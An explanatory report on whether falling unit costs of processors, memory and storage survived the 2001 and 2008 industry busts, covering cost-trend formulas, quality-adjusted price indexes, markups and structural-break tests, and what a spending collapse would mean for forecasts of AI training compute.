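# Whether falling unit costs in computing persist through financial busts, and what a bust would do to AI training compute

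## Unit costs and capital spending: what is being compared

Computing power, data storage and network bandwidth have been getting cheaper for decades, usually by a large percentage each year. Companies' investment in producing and installing them has been much less steady, with long booms and sudden collapses. Researchers have fitted simple formulas to the falling costs, and AI forecasters now use those formulas to estimate how much computing power developers will have in five or ten years. The question is whether the cost of an industry's product keeps falling when investment in that industry drops by a third.

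### What a dollar buys

*Price-performance* is the amount of computing, storage or bandwidth that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates it for AI chips by dividing the total computing performance of the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. *Unit cost* is the inverse, the price of one transistor, one gigabyte or one megabit per second. A *unit-cost trend* is a steady yearly percentage fall in that price.

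Unit costs can mislead when the product itself changes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared 62 technologies by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They concede that this measure is crude, since a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an earlier stand-alone transistor. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) point out that the cost of the Model T dropped smoothly for as long as Ford made it, and then Ford moved on to better cars that cost more. A chart of "the cost of a Ford" would show a break in the trend because the car had changed. Statisticians handle this with a *quality-adjusted price*, an index that removes the effect of product improvements to track the price of the same capability.

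Prices can also diverge from costs. The *markup* is the ratio of a product's price to the maker's average cost of producing it, and most long data series record prices because makers keep their costs private. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at their selling price, which includes a high margin, but values the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is partly why Google's chips look like better value. In a slump, when orders are scarce, prices may fall only because makers accept less profit, without any technical progress.

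*Capital spending* is money spent on long-lived equipment and buildings, such as chip factories, cables and data centres. A *bust* here means a fall in an industry's capital spending of roughly a fifth or more within about two years, usually with a collapse in share prices or credit. When chip buyers cut this spending and stop equipping data centres, chip sales drop almost at once, but when chip makers cut it and stop building factories, the effect on output takes years to appear. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for a new cutting-edge chip factory at four to five years.

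### Spending times price-performance

In a hypothetical example, a terabyte of storage costs $100 at the start and gets 30% cheaper every year. Buyers raise their spending on storage for two years and then cut it by a third.

| Year | Cost per terabyte | Natural logarithm of cost | Spending | Terabytes bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | 4.605 | $60 million | 600,000 |
| 1 | $70.00 | 4.248 | $90 million | 1,286,000 |
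| 2 | $49.00 | 3.892 | $120 million | 2,449,000 |
| 3 | $34.30 | 3.535 | $80 million | 2,332,000 |
| 4 | $24.01 | 3.178 | $80 million | 3,332,000 |
| 5 | $16.81 | 2.822 | $100 million | 5,950,000 |

On an ordinary scale, the cost curve falls steeply and then flattens, because 30% of $100 is a bigger step than 30% of $24, so progress seems to be slowing. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal heights, so the drop from $100 to $70 takes up as much room as the drop from $70 to $49. The logarithm in the third column falls by about 0.357 every year, so the costs form a straight line on this scale, and a real slowdown would appear as a bend in it.

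The last column follows from an identity:

capacity bought = money spent × price-performance

In year 3 spending falls by a third, but buyers get only about 5% less storage than the year before, because each dollar buys 43% more. If the cost had stayed at $49, they would have bought a third less. In year 5 they buy nearly 6 million terabytes if the cost keeps falling, compared with about 2 million if it stalled.

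If unit costs keep falling during a bust, they reduce its effect on purchases of computing power but don't eliminate it. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on chips in one year and $5 billion two years later, and price-performance doubles in between. The company buys the same amount of computing power in both years, so its purchases have stopped growing even though unit costs kept falling. The identity describes the *compute flow*, the computing power bought in a year. The *compute stock*, all the computing power installed and working, still grows in this example if the new chips add more than the company retires.

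The arithmetic is indisputable, but spending and the amount of computing a dollar buys may not move independently. A collapse in spending could also slow the improvement in what a dollar buys, or speed it up for a while.

### Two formulas for a falling cost

The best-known cost trend in computing began with Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since generalised it. In a *Moore-type trend*, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the volume produced:

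c(t) = c(0)e^(−mt)

Here c(0) is the cost at the start, t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. Taking logarithms gives ln c(t) = ln c(0) − mt, a straight line that falls by m each year. In the invented terabyte example, m is 0.357, because e^(−0.357) is 0.70.

Actual costs fluctuate around any such line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore added a random shock to each year's change and tested the model on 53 technologies, making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with recorded costs. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The shocks in this model accumulate, so a bad year can leave cost permanently above its old path even if it then falls at the same yearly rate as before. Evidence that a rate of decline persisted therefore doesn't show that cost returned to its old path. Some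 products have no trend of this kind. Coal's inflation-adjusted price, for example, has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-run direction.

The rival formula is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as the number built so far goes up. In a *Wright-type trend*, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

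c = aZ^(−w)

Z is cumulative production, everything the industry has ever made, and a and w are constants. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate w at 0.68 for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 38%. This formula also plots as a straight line, but only if both cost and cumulative production are on logarithmic scales.

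If production slumps, a Moore-type trend continues at the same yearly rate. A Wright-type trend slows because the industry takes longer to double its cumulative output, but it does not reverse, because cumulative output never shrinks. Capital spending affects a Wright-type trend only indirectly, through output, since existing factories can keep running after their owners stop building new ones.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula, which they credit to Goddard, in which cost depends on *yearly* production through economies of scale. Under that formula, a slump would raise unit cost. It forecast somewhat worse than the others over short horizons. But yearly production rarely fell much in their data, as they acknowledge, so the data could not provide the best test of the formula.

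The same gap in the data makes it hard to choose between Moore and Wright. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that Z = Z(0)e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's formula gives

c = aZ(0)^(−w) × e^(−wrt)

which is a Moore-type trend with m = wr. As long as output grows steadily, the two formulas describe the same line. The estimates that Lafond and colleagues made for three computing products come close to this:

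| Product | Years of data | Yearly decline in log cost (m) | Yearly growth in log cumulative production (r) | m divided by r | w, estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Cumulative production smooths out yearly swings, so even a few bad years help less than one might hope in distinguishing Wright's formula from Moore's. For hard disks, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth was 0.307 for output and 0.128 for cumulative output. It is therefore unsurprising that Wright's formula forecast best in Nagy and colleagues' comparison, with Moore's close behind. Tests of Wright's formula also usually use the actual figures for later production, which a forecaster facing a bust has to guess.

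The effects of accumulated experience and the passage of time can be separated when output rises and then falls for reasons unrelated to cost, as it often did in the Second World War. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered American records on military production, including costs for more than 500 products. Their main example is Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. This is evidence against a simple economies-of-scale explanation, but a single product is not enough to distinguish the effect of experience from that of time. Across all their data, the researchers attribute the fall in costs about equally to each, which would put the truth about halfway between Wright and Moore. An earlier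 study by Mishina had found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped improving when production wound down. Lafond and colleagues report that this does not hold in their wider data, but they also find large differences between products, and armoured cars and bombers are very different from chips.

### The episodes

For computing, the evidence has to come from the industry's own busts. The candidates are the dot-com and telecom crash of 2000–2002, the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and the downturns in memory chips every few years, most recently in 2019 and 2022–2023. Together they cover processors, memory, disks and bandwidth, whose makers saw orders and investment fall by quite different amounts.

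### Why AI forecasts depend on the answer

People have long used computing trends to forecast AI. The short history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on the number of operations per second that the human brain performs. Newer forecasts more often start from *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends this kind of growth to 2030 on the condition that investment keeps growing, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that if the investments fail to generate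 revenue, companies may cut back sharply, which would substantially slow the growth of training compute.

Forecasters do consider a fall in spending, but they pay much less attention to what it would do to price-performance. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run from the money invested in its hardware, the price-performance of that hardware and the length of the run. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, reaching $30 billion for the largest cluster in 2030, against $200 billion in the median scenario. Price-performance is uncertain within each scenario, but its expected path is the same in all of them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also keeps price-performance on the same path when spending slows. It takes OpenAI's own spending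 projections, in which growth slows towards the end of the decade, and converts dollars into operations by assuming that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. The paper then forecasts the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under the projected slowdown, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

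That assumption holds if chip costs follow a Moore-type trend. If they follow a Wright-type trend, lower spending also slows the fall in cost because chipmakers produce fewer chips. The forecast leaves out this second effect, so its four-year delay would be too short. However, a glut could lower chip prices for a year or two if chipmakers cut their markups to clear unsold stock.

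## How to test whether a cost trend survived a bust

Chip prices can fall because chipmakers are clearing unsold stock or because chips have become cheaper to make, and the two look the same on a price chart. The first step in testing a cost trend is therefore to choose what to measure.

### Choosing the series

List prices are the easiest to find, but large buyers often pay less. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) uses Intel's list prices for desktop processors because Intel does not release what customers paid for each chip. It cites a report that put Intel's rebates to the computer maker Dell at $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. In a bust, a chipmaker may keep its list prices unchanged and give bigger discounts, so prices can seem to have stopped falling when buyers are actually paying less.

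Transaction prices are the right series for calculating how much computing a budget will buy next year. A projection five years ahead depends more on whether the maker's own cost per unit kept falling. Researchers usually have to estimate that cost from annual accounts.

Technical indicators avoid money altogether. The usual one for chips is the *technology cycle*, the time the industry takes to shrink the width of a chip's smallest feature by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each cycle roughly halves the area that a component takes up. Discounts can't distort this indicator, but smaller components are not automatically cheaper, as Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, points out. He breaks down the manufacturing cost of a single device, meaning one transistor or one memory cell:

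cost per device = (processing cost per unit of silicon area × area of the chip) ÷ devices per chip

In his baseline case for memory, makers quadruple the devices on a chip every three years, the chip's area doubles, and the cost of processing each square millimetre stays the same. Cost per device then halves every three years, a fall of 21% a year. If each step takes two years, the fall is 29% a year. But if the processing cost per square millimetre also doubled with each step, cost per device would not fall at all, even if each new generation arrived on time.

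### Adjusting for quality

Suppose a maker sells chip A for $600. A year later it launches chip B, which is twice as fast, at $600 and cuts the price of A to $300. The year after that, it sells only B, for $300.

| | Performance score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 100 | $600 | $300 | not sold |
| Chip B | 200 | not sold | $600 | $300 |

The price of a chip has halved in two years, but the chip has also improved. A *matched-model index* handles this by comparing each product only with itself. Chip A halved in price in the first year and chip B in the second, so the index falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a drop of 75%. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, shows how the two figures fit together:

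(B in year 2 ÷ A in year 0) = (B in year 2 ÷ B in year 1) × (B in year 1 ÷ A in year 1) × (A in year 1 ÷ A in year 0)

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 = 0.5 × 2 × 0.5. The middle ratio compares the two chips' prices while both are on sale, and the index leaves it out on the assumption that buyers pay twice as much for B because it is better. The adjustment can be large. Between 1993 and 1999, the average price of Intel's processors fell by 0.5% a quarter, while Aizcorbe's matched-model index fell by 24% a quarter.

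A *hedonic index* measures quality directly. The analyst runs a regression of price on performance across all the chips on sale in two neighbouring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient d is the change in log price for a given level of performance. In the example, a point of performance costs $6 in year 0, $3 in year 1 and $1.50 in year 2, so the hedonic index also falls by 75%.

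The two methods give different results when a maker stops cutting the prices of its older chips. If chip A had stayed at $600 after B arrived, no chip would have changed in price and the matched-model index would have been flat, even though anyone buying B would have got twice the performance for the same money. Within a year of launch, Intel had cut the list price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but it had done so for only about 20% of those it introduced in 2010–2012. For 2009–2013, Byrne and colleagues' preferred hedonic index, which uses only prices from each chip's first year, fell by 42% a year, compared with 6% for the official US producer price index, which then used matched models. *Constructing Price and Quantity Indexes for High Technology Goods* (Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms, 2000) had found that matched models captured quality change well if the data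 were detailed and frequent enough, but in the 1990s Intel still cut prices steeply over a chip's life.

Hedonic indexes depend heavily on how the analyst measures quality. The 42% figure is based on scores from standard computing tasks. When Byrne and colleagues instead used technical characteristics such as clock speed and the number of processing cores, the decline slowed sharply after 2004, much as in the official index. *Measuring Moore's Law*, which builds a hedonic index from very detailed chip characteristics, also finds a slowdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official index, now has a hedonic model for desktop processors that it plans to re-estimate every quarter, possibly with different variables each time. It is safest to choose the quality measure before looking at the bust and then repeat the test with another, because a break that appears under only one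 measure may come from the index.

### Separating markup from cost

Even a perfect quality-adjusted price mixes technical progress with profit. The price of a transistor is the product of the two:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

The first factor is the markup, which you can estimate from a company's accounts. If operating profit is a share B of revenue, costs are 1 − B of revenue, and the markup is 1/(1 − B). A company with a 40% operating margin has a markup of 1.67.

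In this invented bust, the cost of a million transistors falls by 30% every year, while the maker's margin collapses and then recovers.

| | Operating margin | Markup | Cost | Price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bust | 40% | 1.67 | $1.00 | $1.67 | |
| Bust | 10% | 1.11 | $0.70 | $0.78 | −53% |
| Recovery | 40% | 1.67 | $0.49 | $0.82 | +5% |

Someone who saw only the prices would conclude that progress sped up during the bust and stopped when it ended. In practice, markups change enough to cause this mistake. Aizcorbe estimates that shrinking markups accounted for about 12 percentage points of a 38% decline in Intel's price index in 1998. She warns that economists who infer productivity from prices would count those points as technical progress.

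Cost per transistor can also mislead, because it is an average that includes fixed costs. Suppose fixed costs make up 60% of a factory's total when it is full. If output drops by 30%, those costs are spread over fewer chips, and average cost rises to 0.4 + 0.6/0.7 = 1.26 times its old level, although the technology is no worse. A shift towards more expensive products has a similar effect. If cost per transistor stalls but new chip generations keep arriving on schedule, underused factories are a more likely explanation than a failure of technical progress.

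### Searching for a break

Once analysts have a suitable series, they can test whether its rate of decline changed. The standard method, from the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, searches the data for the date of any change. Simply comparing the average rates before and after the year of the crash can mislead, because the rate may have changed earlier or later.

If six yearly changes in log cost are −0.36, −0.34, −0.38, −0.20, −0.24 and −0.22, a single average of −0.29 fits them poorly, with squared deviations that sum to 0.031. Splitting the series after the second year and giving each part its own average lowers the total to 0.020. Splitting after the third year lowers it to 0.0016, the lowest of any split, so that is the estimated break date. With several possible breaks, the number of combinations grows quickly, and Bai and Perron (2003) give an efficient algorithm for searching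 them. Ditzen (2021) provides a package for the statistics program Stata that runs the whole procedure.

Splitting a trend at the best-fitting date will always improve the fit, even in pure noise. The split is therefore evidence of a break only if it improves the fit by more than a search over that many dates would by chance, which is a higher threshold than for a date fixed in advance. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and only then adding breaks one at a time. This order matters for busts because a trend that slows during a bust and then returns to its earlier rate has two breaks, which a test for a single break can easily miss.

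The method has other limitations that matter here:

- Most versions exclude dates near the beginning and end of the data, so they cannot detect a break in a bust that has only just happened.
- Each segment must have a minimum length. If the analyst sets it at 15% of a 30-year series, a three-year bust is too short to count as a segment of its own.
- A change in volatility can look like a change in the average. Casini and Perron warn that this distortion can be severe, and prices often become more erratic in a bust.
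- The standard version assumes that shocks die out. If they accumulate, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, the analyst should test yearly changes in log cost and not its level.

### Measuring the distance from the old trend

When the dates of the bust are already known from spending data, a simpler test is to project the earlier trend through the bust and check whether the actual cost ended up surprisingly far from it, given how noisy the series was before. Farmer and Lafond model log cost as a random walk with drift, where the drift is the constant yearly change in log cost and s is the standard deviation of the random shocks.

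A forecast T years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks of those T years add up, contributing Ts² to the variance of the error. The drift is also only an estimate. Taken from m yearly changes, it has a variance of s²/m, and projecting it T years ahead multiplies that by T². Together they give

variance of the forecast error ≈ s²(T + T²/m)

Suppose a cost fell by an average of 30% a year for 15 years, with s = 0.15, and then by only 20% a year during a three-year bust. In logs, the usual yearly change is ln 0.70 = −0.357 and the change during the bust is ln 0.80 = −0.223. Over three years the gap comes to 0.40, which leaves the cost 49% above the forecast. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √(3 + 9/15) = 0.285, so the cost is only about 1.4 standard deviations above the forecast. Because s is itself an estimate, the test uses Student's t-distribution, which has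 fatter tails than the normal curve. If the trend were unbroken, the forecast would miss by at least this much in either direction about 18% of the time.

Even this calculation makes the forecast look too precise. When Farmer and Lafond tested their model on past data, mean squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, because one bad year tends to follow another. They corrected for this by carrying part of each shock over into the next year, using a parameter set at 0.63 for all technologies. With that correction, the standard deviation in the example rises to 0.36, and the cost is only 1.1 standard deviations off trend.

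Costs of real computing products are noisier than those in the example. The table applies both versions of the formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three of these products. The last two columns show how slowly cost could fall for three years and still end up within two standard deviations of the old trend.

| Series | Usual yearly fall | s | m | Slowest fall, independent shocks | Slowest fall, correlated shocks |
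|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 0.15 | 15 | 15% a year | 11% a year |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 37 | 19% a year | 13% a year |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 0.32 | 19 | 17% a year | 7% a year |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 36 | no fall at all | a rise of 14% a year |

DRAM prices could stay flat for three years, and that would not prove the trend had broken. This partly reflects a general pattern across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, in which costs that fall faster on average also fluctuate more.

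A test this weak cannot establish that a trend survived either. A finding of no significant break may only mean that the bust was short. Waiting for more data helps slowly: if shocks are independent, cost in the invented example would have to keep falling at 20% a year for eight years before it was two standard deviations off trend. Monthly prices don't help much, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points. Other kinds of evidence, such as the maker's costs or the technology cycle, are more useful.

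### Matching costs to spending

The test so far can show, at most, that a cost trend changed. To link the change to a bust, the analyst needs spending figures for the companies whose investment could have affected that cost. These are hard to identify for chips, because a chip may pass through several countries between design and final testing. Flamm notes that the industry reports its data by company and region of sale, but not where the chips were made. Data on American factory investment and on the price of chips sold in America may therefore relate to largely different factories.

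How long a test must run after a bust depends on who cut back. When chip buyers cut back, markups can shrink within months. But a cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so one cancelled in 2001 would not have opened until 2005 or 2006. A test that ended in 2003 would have picked up the effect of lost orders but missed the effect of cancelling the factory.

The longer the lag between a bust and its expected effect on costs, the more likely something else is to interfere. According to Byrne and colleagues, processor clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because of problems with heat. That is close to when the loss of factories cancelled in the dot-com crash would have been felt, so a slower fall in costs in those years could have come from the heat problems, lost investment or both. Trying every lag from zero to six years and reporting the best match makes this worse, since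 it is another search that will find something by chance. The analyst should set the lag from construction times before looking at the costs.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can produce a false result even when the statistics are sound.

- Mixing nominal and constant dollars. This hardly matters for a fast-falling cost: with 3% inflation, a nominal fall of 30% is a real fall of 32%. It matters more for spending, where the choice of price index can hide a bust. If companies spend a third less on computers while a quality-adjusted index of computer prices falls by 30%, "real" investment drops by only 5%. To identify a bust, spending should be adjusted for general inflation only.
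- Reading fire-sale prices as progress. If creditors sell a bankrupt company's $100 million cable for $10 million, the price of its capacity drops by 90%, but the next cable still costs about $100 million to lay. A price counts as evidence of progress only if a maker could cover its costs at that price.
- Starting or ending at a peak. Because the estimated drift depends only on the end points, one unusual year can shift it considerably. Suppose a cost falls by 30% a year for five years, but a shortage has pushed the first year's price 40% above trend. The estimated fall is then 35% a year, and a later return to 30% looks like a slowdown.
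- Choosing technologies because they succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. That suited their purpose, which was to forecast improving technologies, but they applied the filter to each complete series, including the later years that they went on to "forecast". A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was more likely to drop out. To test persistence through a bust, the analyst should choose technologies on their record before it and keep the ones that stalled afterwards.

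## Testing processors in the 2001 and 2008 downturns

Processors are a good first test because one company, Intel, dominated the market, and economists have data on some of its costs as well as its prices. The evidence for 2001 is unusually complete, but economists disagree even about what happened to prices after 2008.

### How far chipmakers cut spending

Chipmakers cut their capital spending by slightly more than half in both downturns, although their sales fell much further in 2001 than in 2008–2009.

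| Year | Chip sales worldwide | Capital spending worldwide | Capital spending as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $204.4 billion | $61 billion | 30% |
| 2001 | $139.0 billion | $44 billion | 32% |
| 2002 | $140.8 billion | $28 billion | 20% |
| 2003 | $166.4 billion | $34 billion | 20% |
| 2007 | $255.6 billion | $54 billion | 21% |
| 2008 | $248.6 billion | $44 billion | 18% |
| 2009 | $226.3 billion | $25 billion | 11% |
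| 2010 | $298.3 billion | $51 billion | 17% |

The sales figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Its *2021 Factbook* (2021) gives the total for 2000, and its *2023 Factbook* (2023) gives the total for 2001. Semiconductor Digest's *Data Bank* reprints the association's totals for 2002 and 2003. The association's release *Global Semiconductor Sales Fell by 2.8 Percent in 2008* (2009) covers 2007 and 2008, and the association later reported the totals for 2009 and 2010.

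The spending figures come from several market-research firms that count slightly differently, so small year-to-year changes mean little. Strategic Marketing Associates put the fall at $33 billion between 2000 and 2002, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor spending to rise worldwide, no upturn for U.S. capital spending* (2003). The 2001 figure is a preliminary Gartner estimate from Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). The 2003 figure comes from the firm iSuppli in Circuits Assembly's *iSuppli*, which also gives an estimate for 2008 that implies about $54 billion for 2007. Gartner's figures for 2008 and 2009 come from Silicon Semiconductor (2009) and Instrument Business Outlook's *Semiconductors* (2009). The last figure is calculated from the 2011 forecast of $59 billion, a 15% rise, in LaPedus's *Five IC makers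 join $3B 'capex club'* (2011).

In 2001 chipmakers lost a third of their sales but cut capital spending by less, and they made their deepest cuts in 2002. American chipmakers were completing large new facilities between 1999 and 2001, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and a half-built factory is expensive to abandon. In 2003 spending was still little more than half its 2000 level. The 2008 bust was much shorter. Spending roughly doubled in 2010, and SEMI (2011), the equipment makers' association, reported that sales of chipmaking equipment rose by a record 148%.

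Official American data show a deeper and longer slump after 2001. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures* survey found that the semiconductor industry raised its capital spending by 60% in 2000 and cut it by 15.6% in 2001. The bureau's separate figures for factories in the United States, reprinted in *NAICS 334413*, fell 71%, from $14.6 billion in 2000 to $4.3 billion in 2003, and were still below $9 billion in 2006. Part of that drop reflects American companies handing more of their production to foundries, the contract manufacturers that make chips to other companies' designs, so it overstates how much the industry as a whole cut back.

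The existing factories mostly kept running. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the services that chip and component makers get from all their equipment, buildings and intellectual property, and the figures are available on FRED, the St Louis Federal Reserve's data service. These services grew by 13.5% in 2000 and 10.6% in 2001, hardly changed in 2002, and then shrank by less than 2% a year in 2003 and 2004. A collapse in new investment stopped the stock from growing for about three years but barely reduced it.

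### Processor prices after the dot-com crash

In 2006 a group of economists used the Federal Reserve's internal price indexes to study whether the trend in chip prices had changed, and why. Their quality-adjusted index for processors fell 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004.

A Bai–Perron test for up to two breaks in quarterly data from 1987 to 2004 identified one in the second quarter of 1994 and another in the last quarter of 2001. Both were significant at the 5% level, and the second had a test statistic of 15.8 against a threshold of 10.1. The date of the second break is less certain than the slowdown itself, because only twelve quarters of data followed it and the method could not place a break in roughly the last eleven. It could not have dated the break to 2003, even if that was when it occurred. An index of all integrated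 circuits showed a break in 1995 but none in 2001.

By 2004, a given amount of processing power cost about four times what the 1994–2001 trend implied. Three years of decline at the earlier rate of 63% a year would have taken a price from $100 to $5, whereas three years at the post-crash rate of 40.5% took it to $21. Even so, prices fell faster after the crash than they had before 1994. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm 2004) gives yearly declines of 37.5% for 1975–85 and 26.7% for 1985–94. Flamm argued that the rates of the late 1990s were unlikely to last because they far exceeded what smaller components alone could deliver.

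Chipmakers also cut spending during the boom years. IC Insights' *Semiconductor Capital Spending Rebound Fails to Materialize in 2015* (2016) lists six periods since 1983 in which their capital spending dropped at double-digit rates. One of them, 1997–98, was in the middle of the seven years when processor prices fell fastest.

### Why prices slowed when the technology did not

To explain the slowdown, the economists split the price per transistor into markup and cost, using Intel's accounts and its shipments of each chip. They based the markup on operating profit rather than net income, because gains on Intel's shares in other companies made up more than a third of its reported net income in 2000. They also subtracted an estimate of the value of employees' stock options, which accounting rules then let companies leave out of their costs.

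| Contribution to the average yearly change in price | 1988–94 | 1994–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | +2.8 points | −5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Cost per transistor | −32.1 points | −34.7 points | −25.5 points |
| Other quality improvements and measurement error | +0.2 points | −25.0 points | −23.4 points |
| Total, including a small interaction term | −30.0% | −63.1% | −40.5% |

Intel's markup sank after 2000 and then recovered. During the recovery its prices fell more slowly than its costs, which is what the invented bust in the previous section would lead one to expect. The swing in the markup, from −5.3 to +11.2, accounts for 16.5 points of a slowdown of 22.6, and the slower fall in cost for another 9.2. (The interaction term offsets some of this.)

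How much of the slowdown is attributed to markup and how much to cost depends on where the periods are split. The second period ends in 2001, when the markup was at its lowest, so the third period includes the whole recovery. If the periods are split at 2000 instead, the markup's share falls to 5 points and cost becomes the main reason for the slowdown. The economists therefore declined to give the two precise weights.

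The bottom row of the table covers improvements that a transistor count doesn't measure. In the late 1990s these included cache, a small store of frequently used data on the chip, and faster links between the processor and the rest of the computer. Buyers also became more willing to pay for speed as the internet spread. The combined contribution was almost as large after the crash as before it.

The remaining measure, cost per transistor, fell by 25.5% a year after 2001, compared with 34.7% before. After three years, this slower decline left cost about 48% above its old path. If Intel's costs were as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's transistor series, a forecast from seven years of data would have a standard error of about 0.50 in logs. The 48% gap is about 0.40 in logs, so it would be well within ordinary variation.

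There is also good reason to think the slowdown came from how the costs were calculated. The economists divided all of Intel's operating costs, including research and overheads, by the number of transistors it shipped. American chipmakers did not cut research in line with sales, and the Semiconductor Industry Association reports that it took a larger share of their revenue in 2001 and 2002. Weak sales spread research and overheads over fewer transistors, and a shift towards costlier processors would also have raised the average cost per transistor.

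Intel gave the economists a second series that avoids most of these problems. It covers only the cost of producing Intel's newest high-volume processors from 1995 to 2005, without research or other overheads. Cost per transistor fell by about 35% a year throughout, with no visible change in the trend in 2001. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that a unit-cost trend in computing survived a bust. However, a company could keep production costs falling by spending more and more on research, and this series would not include that spending.

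The technology cycle, the time needed to shrink the smallest features by 30%, gives the same answer without relying on Intel's accounts. Chipmakers first produced chips in volume with 130-nanometre features in 2001, 90-nanometre features in 2003 and 65-nanometre features in 2005. The number of cycles between 2001 and 2005 is

ln(130 ÷ 65) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.7) = 1.94

so each took about 2.1 years. The same calculation gives about 2.2 years for 1995–2001 and three years for 1969–1993. Intel reached 90 nanometres a year after the first producer but had 65-nanometre processors on sale in 2005. The industry's own planning document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, also had memory makers on a two-year cycle as late as 2004. Its entries for processors were harder to interpret, but industry experts told the economists that the cycle had not lengthened there either.

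Some of this progress was already under way when the bust began. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm explains that the cost of processing a silicon wafer, the disc from which chips are cut, rises with each generation, and that chipmakers periodically offset this by moving to larger wafers. They adopted 300-millimetre wafers around 2002, when spending was at its lowest. These had 2.25 times the area of the 200-millimetre wafers they replaced. The industry had spent years preparing this change, which helped hold down production costs during the bust. Another bust might not coincide with a similar change.

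Intel's cost series also ends in 2005, just when the effects of cancelling factories in 2001 would have begun to show. The 65-nanometre generation arrived on time that year, but data from 2006 and 2007 would provide a stronger test.

### What 2001 says about Moore and Wright

A slump slows a Wright-type trend only if it slows production. In 2001 the industry's revenue fell by a third, but its transistor output still rose. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, estimated that output grew by 83% in 2000, 19% in 2001 and 59% in 2002.

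Summing his yearly figures gives growth in cumulative production of about 73% in 2000 and 50% in 2001. With the exponent of 0.85 that Lafond and colleagues estimated for transistors, Wright's formula predicts that costs would fall by 37% in 2000, 29% in 2001, and about 30% in each of the next two years. A Moore-type trend would have predicted the same percentage fall every year.

Intel's steady 35% is closer to Moore's formula, but this is weak evidence. Memory chips contained about 92% of the transistors made in 2000, so the output figures mostly describe memory, not processors. A change from 37% to 30% a year is also too small to detect in three years of noisy data. The worst sales slump in the industry's history was a weak test of the two formulas because people kept buying more transistors every year.

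### The dispute over prices after 2008

Chipmakers protected spending on new technology even more clearly in the 2008 downturn. Spending on manufacturing equipment fell by 46% in 2009, but makers of logic chips, which include processors, cut theirs by only 26%. They spent most of what remained on moving to the next generation, according to a Gartner analyst in siliconindia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*. By the end of the year, the large companies were spending again. A chipmaker can halve its investment without falling behind technically if it postpones extra capacity but still pays for the next process.

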